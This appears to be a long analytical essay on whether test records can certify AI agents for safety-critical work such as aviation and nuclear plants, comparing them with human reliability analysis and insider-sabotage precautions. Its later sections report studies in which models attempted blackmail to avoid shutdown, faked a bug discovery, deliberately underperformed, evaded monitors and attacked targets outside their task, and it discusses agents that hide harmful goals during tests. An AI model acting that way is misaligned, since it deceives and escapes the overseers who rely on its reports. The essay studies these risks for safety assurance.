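The FAA rejects the comparison between AI systems and pilots. One principle in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The agency says an AI system may perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot or a member of the crew.

One of the FAA's reasons is that calling an automated system a copilot might suggest that the system is responsible for what it does. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task passes to the system's designer. Pilots also have reasons to be careful that a model lacks, because a regulator can suspend their licences and their own mistakes can kill them.

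This is a good reason to keep the designer accountable, but it does not show that exams are poor evidence. A regulator could issue the licence to the manufacturer, require the model to pass a check ride and hold the manufacturer liable for any accident. Tate and colleagues' scheme would allow this.

The other reason is more damaging to the check-ride argument. The FAA says that even when software performs a human task, its malfunctions differ notably from a person's. A pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, and may try to reason with it. An examiner may also expect human-like failures, because check-ride exercises are based on decades of experience with human mistakes.

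The FAA also explains why its usual methods do not work for learned systems. Engineers normally trace each detailed requirement back to a more general one, up to the requirements for the whole aircraft. Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters in this way. Engineers also have trouble listing the ways a network might fail, since some of its abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance. The agency suggests extensive stress tests of the AI component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. It therefore accepts that certification will have to rely more on behavioural evidence, but it wants this evidence to be part of the equipment certification process.

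The FAA repeated its position in the 2025 framework, which advises against using even the words "teaming" and "assistant". For "autonomous" tasks, which the pilot has no means of performing, the framework requires the automation to reliably identify and carry out the right behaviour in all possible operating conditions, which no check ride could establish for a human pilot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is less strict about vocabulary, and its 2023 AI roadmap includes a category called human-AI teaming. But EASA does not propose to license models as pilots either. In its guidance, it asks for "learning assurance", which covers the training data and process as well as tests of the finished model.

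### Do a model's abilities go together?

A check ride takes a few hours, yet a pilot who passes may carry passengers through situations that no examiner tested. This is reasonable because examiners can assume a great deal about people. They don't separately test whether a candidate who lands well in a crosswind can also recognize a runway or understand a rephrased instruction from the controller, since such a candidate almost certainly can.

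Suppose nine in ten candidates are competent and fail any given exercise with probability 0.001, while the tenth is generally poor and fails any given exercise with probability 0.2. To pass the exam, a candidate must pass all ten exercises. A poor candidate has about an 11% chance of passing (0.8^10), and nearly every competent one will pass. Among those who pass, only about one in 84 is a poor pilot, compared with one in ten before the exam. Because poor candidates are poor at everything, a pass is also evidence of how a pilot will perform on tasks the exam didn't include.

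Now suppose a model handles 950 of 1,000 possible situations perfectly and always fails in the other 50, which have nothing obvious in common. It has about a 60% chance of passing an exam of ten random situations (0.95^10). If it passes, the examiner has learned that those ten situations are safe and almost nothing about the remaining 990. A longer exam would help, but only by checking more situations one by one.

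Real pilots and models both fall somewhere between these extremes. The crews on the 737 MAX flights were competent in general but had trouble with a particular combination of alerts. A model that does better than other models in mathematics often does better in programming too, so a test of one ability provides some information about others.

Even if good models tend to be good at many things, an examiner must also be able to infer that a model that passes a hard exercise will manage an easier one that nobody tried. Results from office work give reason to doubt that inference. Claude Fable 5.1 would have earned an excellent grade on an exam set in Lia and Dipta's tidy simulated world, where it succeeded on nearly every task, but it failed almost half of the tasks once everyday hazards were present.

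The naval dissertation *Certifying an Autonomous System* reports a similar result for an aircraft. In flight tests, an autonomous system could perform a task normally reserved for qualified pilots under controlled conditions, but could not complete it in unanticipated conditions that would call for a pilot's judgement. This shows that a machine can pass the part of a test that is easy to write down and still lack the ability the test is meant to sample. The result covers only one system and one task, so it does not show how a current model would perform.

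Training can widen this gap. Flight students also practise the manoeuvres that examiners will ask for, but practising an engine failure teaches them something about flying in general. A model that has practised the exam's scenarios thousands of times may have learned mostly how to handle those scenarios. The Stuttgart researchers would therefore need to test their AI pilots on scenarios that differ substantially from those the instructor program demonstrates.

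Models suit licensing better than people do in one respect, because an engineer can check in seconds that a model's parameters have not changed since its exam. Examiners test pilots every year partly because they have no such check for people. The FAA calls a model with fixed parameters "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which continues to change in service. Forgetting and bad habits do not invalidate a fixed model's exam result, but changes in air traffic or the aircraft's sensors may.

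Developers can also test whether an exam works for models more thoroughly than aviation could for pilots. They might give 20 models an exam of 50 scenarios, then run each model through 10,000 others that its developers had not seen. If the models that passed also did well on the other scenarios, with no group of scenarios in which any of them regularly failed, passing the exam would be some evidence that a new model of the same kind would do well too. If some models passed but then failed whenever two instruments disagreed, the examiners would know to add scenarios of that kind. They would have to repeat the comparison when developers changed how they built or trained their models, because the new models' abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

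## What is known about human minds and about models besides their behaviour

An examiner who passes a pilot after a few hours relies on a lot of knowledge about people that comes from outside exams. The argument from operators omits this knowledge. Its first premise is that nobody can inspect an operator's reasoning as they would a design, and its third is that regulators accept operators on behavioural evidence. Whether these premises hold depends partly on what "opaque" means.

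### Three senses of "opaque"

People call a system opaque when they cannot observe its mechanism, cannot understand it, or cannot check it against a specification. A system can be opaque in one sense and not in another. For example, meteorologists can observe the weather and understand much of it, but they have no specification to check it against.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an older post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of a system that people could inspect fully but not understand well. If engineers could copy a whole human brain into a computer today, they could search every bit of the copy, but it would still be mostly a black box because neuroscientists cannot yet explain how brains work.

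According to Bloomfield and Rushby, checking a system against a specification involves three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that anything in the system beyond the requirements does no harm. Nobody could complete the third task for a person. A reactor operator has opinions, debts and family quarrels, and no engineer can prove that none of them will ever affect the job. A general-purpose language model presents a similar difficulty because its training included material the plant does not need, such as novels, recipes and computer code.

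| | Can assessors observe the mechanism? | Do they understand it? | Can they check it against a specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | Hardly at all | Partly | No |
| Learned model | Completely | A little | No |

The first premise is therefore right about observation and specifications, but it overlooks how much people understand about each other.

### What psychology adds to an operator's record

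Psychologists have studied memory, attention and habit for more than a century. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) applies their work to control rooms. The agency wanted it because analysts' results varied widely and existing HRA methods had no adequate theory of how people make sense of complicated situations. The team reviewed thousands of papers and reports on laboratory experiments, simulated emergencies and field work.

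The review starts with the five functions that IDHEAS later used, including detection and understanding, and traces how each can fail. For example, a crew may fail to detect a problem because an operator did not perceive a signal. The operator may have missed it because people can attend to only a limited amount at a time. Too many meaningful signals can overload them, and they may not notice a faint one.

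To explain how people understand a situation, the NRC relies on a theory that they fit new information into a frame, a mental picture of what is going on. The frame affects what information they look for next. This theory fits the accident at Three Mile Island well. Once the crew believed that the reactor system was full, they had less reason to look for a leak.

The review also describes slips, in which people do something other than what they planned. Slips typically happen to skilled people doing familiar tasks while their attention is elsewhere. An assessor who knows this won't expect long experience to eliminate them, and will ask about interruptions as well as training.

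Such knowledge makes tests more informative. In the earlier exam example, a model that failed in 50 of 1,000 situations had about a 60% chance of passing ten random tests. Suppose a human operator also fails in 50 of 1,000 situations, but the examiner expects from psychology that failures are likely when instruments conflict. If instruments conflict in 100 of the situations, and all 50 failures are among them, the operator has only about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of passing ten random tests from those 100.

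The theory has gaps because researchers more often study how people succeed at a task than when they fail. The NRC's team therefore had to infer many of the links between working conditions and errors, and it describes these inferences as expert judgement. The review also gives no method for calculating human error probabilities (HEPs), so it is a better guide to where errors will occur than to how often.

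### Explanations and motives

Operators can also explain what they did. The explanation will be incomplete, because people have no access to most of what their brains do, and it may be wrong. But colleagues can check parts of it. If an operator says she stopped a pump because the water level was high, an engineer can look up the level at that moment, and an instructor can find out whether other crews would have drawn the same conclusion. If they would have, and the conclusion was wrong, the plant needs to change its training.

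Assessors can also assume that most operators want much the same things other people want. A pilot who wants to survive the flight has a reason to avoid every kind of crash, including kinds that no examiner has thought of. People have long relied on such motives when they could not inspect something directly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Code of Hammurabi, which nearly 4,000 years ago prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. The penalty gave the builder a strong reason to make the walls sound, even if the owner could not judge them.

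Good motives do not prevent honest mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island. A few people lack the usual motives, so plants and airlines need other precautions against deliberate harm.

A defender of the third premise could object that psychologists learned all this by observing behaviour. They did, but they mostly observed people other than the operator. Their findings apply to a newly hired operator because human brains and needs are much alike. The premise is false if it means that regulators rely only on the operator's own record. It is easier to defend if it also covers research on people in general, but then the fifth premise requires more, because a model's test results would be as informative as an operator's only if there were comparable research on systems like it.

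### Reading and changing a model's internal values

Developers can record every internal value of a model during a run, change some of them and repeat the run from the same starting point, which no psychologist can do with a crew. Working out what the values mean is difficult, and a young field called interpretability aims to do this.

One recent tool translates some of the values into words. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. At every layer it has a long list of numbers for each token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read these lists. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is:

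word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one layer. *J* is a table of how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. *W* is the model's own table for turning the final layer into scores for possible next tokens. The highest-scoring words are those that *h* makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts. The model may never say them in the run under study.

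#### A blackmail test

In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed its internal patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words and repeated the test. This time the model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%).

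If the 180 clean runs had been independent, the 3/*n* rule would have put the blackmail rate below about 1.7%. That figure would have been misleading for situations the model took to be real. Removing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 7% is not an estimate of its blackmail rate in a real company either. But the experiment showed that the model's good record depended partly on its recognising the situation as artificial, which more runs of the original test would not have shown.

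The J-lens can also reveal dishonesty in ordinary work. When a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed to find a software bug, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before the model's text contained any hint of deception. A plant could use such readings to alert its crew before an AI agent acts.

#### The start of a psychology of models

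Gurnee and colleagues also found limits that resemble those of human attention. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the J-lens readings at a time. The model could keep two concepts active at once, but had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept.

An assessor might therefore test whether an agent makes more errors when it must handle two unrelated problems. The NRC's review uses research on human attention in this way, though the J-lens study does not measure error rates in anything like plant work. Human psychology can also be a misleading guide to models. People's short-term memory fades within seconds, whereas a model can retrieve internal values from much earlier in the text without loss.

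Anthropic was studying its own products, but outsiders have examined the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers and say the report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

The J-lens has serious limits. It gives single tokens, so a reader has to guess how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related. Some readings make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The J-lens also misses much of what a model does automatically. For example, a model can count the characters in a line and start a new line at the right point without the count appearing in the readings. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might escape notice in the same way if training had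 made it automatic enough, and they do not claim that monitoring these readings is sufficient.

The readings also do not supply a specification. An engineer who finds "fake" in them while an agent is reporting a water level has good reason to stop the agent. But because no document states what the numbers inside the model should be, the engineer cannot conclude from a lack of suspicious readings that a report is correct.

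### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Many current models also write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is in one respect better than an operator's explanation, because the model writes it beforehand and on every run. A second program can read the reasoning and stop an action that looks dangerous. But the text may leave out some of what led to the action.

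OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

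These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides encoded reasoning in ordinary text. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks.

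The number of flags is hard to interpret if the monitor relies on the reasoning. Suppose each model takes 100 harmful actions, and the monitor catches 80 of the older model's but only 40 of the newer one's. The newer model gets half as many flags without behaving any better. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other tests, so the improvement may well be real, but an assessor would need to know how many harmful actions the monitor misses. Event reports from nuclear plants have a similar weakness.

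OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The fall in monitorability was a known risk. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

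A plant can still make limited use of an agent's written reasoning. It could require the agent to state which gauges it read and what they showed, and ordinary software could compare the statement with the plant's records. This would catch an invented reading even if the agent's real reasons were unknown. A safety case that relied on the reasoning to reveal bad intentions would need new evidence for each version of the model.

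### "People are black boxes too"

Vijay Pande, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of this argument in the *New York Times* in 2018. In the essay, which his firm republished as *Why We Shouldn't Fear AI in Healthcare* (Pande, 2020), he considers a doctor who has made a diagnosis. She can mention some of the evidence, but she cannot say exactly how her training, her colleagues' experience and her own hunches combined to produce the diagnosis. Pande concludes that AI is no less transparent than doctors have always been. He even considers it more transparent, because engineers can audit a model and build tools to interpret it.

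In *Fear the Black Box*, the technologist Robin Berjon rejects two hidden assumptions in this argument: that people and AI are opaque in the same way, and that opacity is all that matters for trust. A doctor's colleagues want reasoning in steps they can follow and repeat, so that they can find the step where she went wrong. They don't ask which of her neurons fired. Such reasoning matters most when a conclusion is surprising. A doctor can defend an unexpected diagnosis to her colleagues, whereas an unexplained one from a machine could be "a flash of genius or a bug".

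Both essays predate today's language models, and parts of both are out of date. Pande was right that researchers would be able to examine models in ways they cannot examine brains, as the J-lens shows, but he treats being able to observe a mechanism as the same as understanding it. Berjon complained that much of machine learning offered little more than a list of neurons firing. Models can now give reasons in steps a colleague could follow, though the experience with Astra shows why an assessor cannot assume those steps are complete.

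Pande's comparison shows that a regulator who licenses operators cannot consistently reject a model just because nobody can check its reasoning against a specification. But it gives no reason to think that 300 clean runs are as informative about a model as about a crew, because assessors know much more about people in general than about models.

Berjon accepts that some black boxes may be worth using, and proposes testing them with clinical trials. Doctors prescribe some drugs without a solid understanding of how they work, because trials have shown that they are safe and effective. Drug trials are a better precedent for opaque AI than the doctor's mind, because they don't depend on explanations or shared motives.

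Assurance modelled on drug trials would share their limits. If none of 3,000 patients has a serious reaction, the 3/*n* rule supports a rate of no more than about one in 1,000, and only for patients like those in the trial. A company that changes a drug's active ingredient cannot simply rely on the old trial, and a developer who retrains a model has much the same problem. Drug trials also have an advantage that tests of models may lack, because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested and act differently.

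## Deliberate harm by operators

Unlike a drug, an operator can intend to cause harm. Simulator sessions and error records measure how well operators perform when they are trying to do their job, but provide little evidence about whether one might someday try to cause an accident. Safety analysts therefore treat deliberate harm separately from error.

Suppose an engineer finds the valve to the backup pump shut a month after maintenance. Four kinds of behaviour could explain it:

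| Kind | What the technician did | Acted as planned? | Knowingly broke a rule? | Wanted harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Meant to open the valve but turned the one beside it | No | No | No |
| Mistake | Wrongly believed that the valve should stay shut | Yes | No | No |
| Violation | Skipped the required check of the valve to finish on time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | Left the valve shut so that the pump would fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

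Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines the first three similarly, and groups slips with lapses, such as forgetting a step. It describes violations as usually well meant and rarely malicious.

One accident can involve several kinds. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason finds the first three in the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The planners of an electrical test made mistakes, an operator's slip let the reactor's power fall too low, and the crew then deliberately disabled safety systems so the test could go ahead. Nobody wanted to destroy the reactor. The device under test was a safety measure, intended to power the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes before diesel generators could take over.

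Slips and mistakes are the main subject of HRA. Analysts can use THERP's tables for slips, and THERP's diagnosis curve or ATHEANA for mistakes made in good faith.

### Breaking rules without wishing harm

HRA covers violations only in part. Bell and Swain count deliberate shortcuts as errors, and Swain and Guttmann warned in their 1980 draft that analysts who assume people always do as they are told will probably set their HEPs too low. A later method, which the NRC describes in its lecture, uses eight decision trees, including one for deliberate violations, to estimate the chance that a crew fails to respond.

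Analysts can predict some violations because the causes are visible in the workplace. Reason gives an example from British Rail, whose rules prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. Shunters had to break the rule to join those wagons without delay, and each year the buffers trapped and killed some of them. An analyst who measured the couplings could have foreseen the violation without knowing anything about the shunters' characters.

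Violations can also be common. Reason cites a survey of about 4,000 people at a British petrochemical plant, in which only 10% said they used the written procedures during maintenance work. Some workers explained that the job would never get done if they followed the procedures to the letter. THERP's figures for following a written procedure would be a poor guide to maintenance at that plant.

A study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform predicted who would break rules. Four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: whether the operators expected to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity to work differently, how skilled and powerful they felt, and how well the work was planned. This is a strong result for a study of behaviour, but it comes from one platform. The four factors also explain differences between workers, whereas a human error probability (HEP) must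 give the chance that someone skips a particular step.

An analyst who does have such a figure can put it in the usual calculation. In the earlier valve example, a technician leaves the valve shut with a probability of 0.008, and a checker misses the error one time in ten. If the checker also skips the check on one occasion in five, the chance of missing the error is:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28

The valve then stays shut with a probability of about 0.0022, nearly three times the original 0.0008. Skipping the check does harm only if the technician has also made an error. Reason similarly argues that breaking a rule may be harmless by itself, but that an error made while breaking it can be fatal.

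### The assumption of good faith

Bell and Swain, who wrote their procedure to accompany the final THERP handbook of 1983, state that "malevolent behavior (deliberate acts of sabotage and the like) is not considered", and assume that all staff do what they believe is best for the plant. Swain and Guttmann exclude it too in their draft of the handbook, which they wrote for errors by people who "intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail". The NRC's lecture also excludes sabotage and terrorism from the scope of a nuclear PRA.

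An HEP is therefore the chance that people fail when they are trying to succeed. An HEP of 0.01 for starting the backup cooling is no evidence that an operator who wanted to damage the fuel would start it 99 times in 100.

Analysts exclude sabotage because its probability doesn't follow the same pattern as that of an error. Under given conditions, a technician turns the wrong valve by mistake with some frequency, which is no higher on the day before the plant will need the pump, but a saboteur can choose to act on that day.

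With the failure rates used earlier, a loss of normal cooling coincides with failures of both the crew and the automatic system about once in a million years, if the three are independent. But an operator who wants to damage the fuel could make all three happen together by waiting until the automatic system is out for maintenance, shutting off the normal cooling and leaving the backup off. Even THERP's formula for complete dependence would not correct the estimate, because it links the second failure to the first but still treats the loss of cooling as a chance event.

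A saboteur can also look for the weakest safeguard. Suppose there are ten ways to disable a pump, each with its own safeguard. Nine of the safeguards fail one time in 1,000, and the tenth fails one time in five. If errors are spread evenly over the ten, about 2% of them will get past the safeguards. A saboteur who knows the plant will choose the tenth way and succeed 20% of the time. Improving the other nine safeguards would not reduce the saboteur's chance of success.

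For a given kind of sabotage, the calculation is closer to this:

risk per year = attempts per year × P(success of the best plan available to the saboteur)

Engineers can study the second factor, for example by asking experts to look for ways around the plant's defences and by staging mock attacks, though they may still miss the best plan of attack. The first factor depends on people's motives, which engineers can't learn by examining the plant.

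HRA can still be useful for estimating how defenders respond to an attack. In *Human Reliability Assessment for Physical Security*, Rownak, Olatubosun and colleagues (2022) consider the guards who must stop the attackers and the operators who must limit the damage. They want better estimates partly because guards make up about a fifth of an American nuclear plant's workforce, and a plant needs good evidence before it can safely employ fewer. However, they advise against directly applying existing HRA methods, which were made for equipment failures, because people under attack face far greater stress and some may flee, fight or freeze. They propose new performance-shaping factors for these conditions but do not model the attacker.

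### Protection against insiders

Security specialists call someone who misuses authorised access an insider. The motive may be money, revenge, ideology or a threat from someone else. Unlike outside attackers, insiders know the plant and have authority over some of its equipment. They can use the plant's own tools, spread their preparations over months and try a small breach first to see whether anyone notices. Even the guards can be a weak point, because some sites search everyone except them.

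Nuclear regulators assume that a plant may have a malicious insider and require precautions without waiting for an estimate of how often insiders will attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) combines measures that keep untrustworthy people out and limit insiders' opportunities with measures that detect, delay and stop a harmful act. A 2009 NRC rule on physical protection requires each nuclear power plant to have an insider mitigation programme.

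#### Checks on people

Before American nuclear workers can enter sensitive areas alone, the plant checks their identity, employment history and criminal record, and arranges a psychological assessment. The checks continue after hiring through behavioural observation, which requires supervisors and colleagues to report changes that might make a person a risk, such as signs of drug use or sudden hostility towards the company.

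The US Department of Energy has a similar system, the Human Reliability Program, for people with access to sensitive materials and facilities. *Human Reliability Program Workshop* lists its elements, which include supervisor, security, medical and psychological evaluations. Despite its name, the programme has little in common with HRA, because it assesses whether a person can be trusted, while HRA estimates how often a task goes wrong.

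Screening is of limited use when saboteurs are very rare. Suppose one worker in 100,000 would commit sabotage, and an assessment identifies 90% of saboteurs but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Dismissing everyone flagged would remove about 1,100 trustworthy workers for each saboteur, and would still miss one saboteur in ten.

#### Limits on what one person can do

Regulators therefore also limit the harm that a trusted person could do. Plants give people access only to the areas and equipment their jobs require. If the technicians who maintain the automatic cooling system cannot operate the normal cooling, no single technician can carry out the whole plan described above.

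For some tasks, a two-person rule requires a second qualified person to be present, so a saboteur must deceive or recruit someone. The second person must be able to recognise a wrong action and either stop it or raise the alarm, so a colleague who does not understand the equipment provides little protection. Squaring the probability that one worker is willing to commit sabotage would overstate the rule's benefit, because saboteurs who can influence the rota will choose their partners. If one worker in 10,000 is willing, squaring gives one willing pair in 100 million, but that figure assumes workers are paired at random.

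Physical protection includes fences, locked doors, alarms and armed guards. Plants design it to defeat a defined set of attackers, which the NRC calls the design-basis threat. This set includes insiders who act alone and insiders who help outsiders, for example by disabling an alarm. A plant must be able to defend itself against these attackers even if nobody expects an attack.

These precautions help explain why regulators can use HEPs that assume good faith. HRA covers people who are trying to do the job, and a separate security system deals with the rest. The third premise of the argument from operators, that acceptance rests on behavioural evidence, leaves out the security system. Most of that system would still be needed if every crew had a perfect simulator record.

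### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 was on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its 2016 final report that the co-pilot had planned the crash in order to kill himself. He held a valid licence, and his instructors and examiners had rated him above standard. Colleagues who had flown with him in the preceding months reported no concerns to the investigators about his behaviour in flight.

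His medical history contained warning signs. He had interrupted his pilot training in 2008 because of depression, and later received a medical certificate with a special condition. In December 2014 he again began seeking help for symptoms of mental illness. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither he nor his private doctors reported this to the airline or the aviation authority.

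The BEA gave several reasons for this silence. The medical system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses between examinations, and this pilot probably feared losing his career. He also had no insurance to replace his income. German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public should override a doctor's duty of confidentiality. The BEA recommended clearer rules for doctors, support from fellow pilots, and protection against loss of income. Stricter reporting alone might lead pilots to avoid doctors.

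Airlines had installed reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to protect flights from hijackers. A pilot inside could refuse entry even to someone with the emergency code. The captain tried to get back in but could not break the door down. The door would have passed a test against hijackers, but it protected the flight only when the dangerous person was outside the cockpit.

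As an insider, the co-pilot could also rehearse. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he briefly set the selected altitude to 100 feet several times. Air traffic control had already cleared the aircraft to descend, so nobody noticed anything unusual.

The Germanwings crash is evidence that tests and a good record are not enough to rule out deliberate harm. The co-pilot's check rides had measured his skill correctly, and more of them would only have confirmed it. Better medical reporting might have stopped him, as might a way for the captain to get back into the cockpit.

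#### The two-person cockpit

Within days of the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. US airlines already did this, usually by having a flight attendant come in when one pilot left. The attendant could not fly the aircraft but could open the door or call for help.

In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that it had not made flights safer, and that opening the cockpit door more often and for longer created its own security risk.

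Their objection is reasonable. A flight attendant may be unable to stop a determined pilot, and a pilot can sometimes crash a plane deliberately within seconds, even with a colleague in the next seat. But the descent of flight 9525 took about ten minutes, and someone inside the cockpit could have had time to open the door. How much the rule would help depends on how the next pilot plans to crash, so a count of past accidents cannot settle the question.

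### Counting deliberate acts

A defender of HRA could still object that analysts can count acts of sabotage, as they count errors, without knowing what anyone was thinking. Banks estimate fraud losses this way, even though fraudsters choose their targets. On this view, analysts could do the same for sabotage if they had records of enough workers over enough years.

Airline crash records allow only a rough estimate of how often pilots crash planes deliberately. From 1994 to 2015, investigators attributed at least three crashes to deliberate acts by pilots: Royal Air Maroc in 1994, LAM Mozambique in 2013 and Germanwings in 2015. American and local investigators disagreed about the cause of two others, SilkAir in 1997 and EgyptAir in 1999. Airlines made several hundred million flights in those years, so the rate was very roughly one deliberate crash per 100 million flights.

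If flights last two hours on average, this count works out to about five fatal accidents per billion flying hours, several times the one per billion that the 1% rule allows for pilots' illness. An airline regulator can reasonably conclude that the problem deserves attention, even though any particular pilot is extremely unlikely to cause a crash deliberately.

The estimate is imprecise, however, because a count of three would not be surprising if the true average were anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8 crashes in such a period. The number of acts is also uncertain, because a successful saboteur may leave evidence that looks like an accident. An event report that records a shut valve does not show which row of the table at the start of this section explains it.

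The record for nuclear plants is less informative. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years without any known case of an employee deliberately damaging the fuel in the core. By the 3/*n* rule, that gives an upper bound of about one in 6,700 per reactor-year, which is far above the accident frequencies in a typical PRA. Insiders have done lesser damage. In 2014 someone, suspected by investigators to be an insider, drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel plant in Belgium, shutting the reactor down for months.

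Even a precise count would not show how well a particular barrier works. Banks see fraud often enough to notice within weeks when thieves change their methods, and they can absorb most single losses, whereas a nuclear plant might learn of a new method only from a disaster. An analyst also cannot estimate the risk by multiplying a past rate of attempts by the average failure rate of the plant's locks and alarms, because an insider will look for the lock or alarm that fails most often.

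The count also depends on the precautions in force at the time. If few nuclear workers have attempted sabotage, one reason may be that plants screen them, watch for changes in their behaviour and rarely leave one person able to do serious damage. A plant that relaxed those precautions because sabotage is rare could not assume it would stay rare. The rate also reflects the motives of the people counted, so it cannot be used to estimate the rate among operators whose motives might differ.

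## AI systems whose goals differ from their designers'

Human reliability analysis (HRA) assumes that operators are trying to do their jobs. An assessor who interprets an AI agent's test results as an error probability makes the same assumption about the agent, but it may be false if the agent is misaligned. The fifth premise of the argument from operators, that behavioural evidence carries the same weight for AI systems as for people, depends on this assumption.

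Suppose that the agent in charge of the backup cooling has completed 300 separate, realistic test scenarios without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure probability in such scenarios is no more than about 0.01. The same figure applies in the plant only if:

- the agent has the same dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways, in service as in the tests
- its failures do not depend on being unobserved
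- its failures do not seek out harm, so they are no more likely on the days when they would do the most damage.

A pump meets these conditions, and most crews come close. A saboteur violates them by behaving well in tests, waiting until nobody is watching, and acting when it will do the most harm.

A misaligned agent may simply care more about finishing quickly than its designers intended. Such an agent will probably skip checks in tests as well as in deployment, and the testers will notice. An agent that has a harmful goal and a reason to hide it is harder to detect.

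### Do tests bring out the same dispositions?

A test can miss a disposition if it never creates the conditions that bring it out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model. It attributes the failures to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole runs and then restored limited access.

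A model can behave well in testing and misbehave later without having a hidden goal. If it tries something forbidden only after six hours without success, a one-hour test will not reveal this behavior.

Test results conflict on whether GPT-6 Astra is safer than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the task, in 29.2%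 of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's review, adds that Astra sometimes took out-of-scope actions even when the task stated its limits explicitly.

These results are compatible, because the tests set different tasks. In addition, UK AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so if Astra is the more skilful hacker, its percentage would be higher even if both models tried equally often. But an assessor who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to stay within its limits.

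An average over ordinary work can mislead in the same way. Socket reports that in OpenAI's simulated programming work, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour only 34 times, about once every 1,600 tasks. A company that knew only this figure might have given Astra wide permissions in its network.

Defenders of the argument from operators can reply that testers only need to choose the right tasks. This reply is good for an agent with one job, since testers can take its emergencies from the plant's PRA and add long runs, missing readings and tasks with no permitted solution. Realistic tests also give developers a target. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. However, even a test that copies the plant's work perfectly may differ from the real work if the agent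 can tell that it is being tested.

### Does the agent behave differently when it recognises a test?

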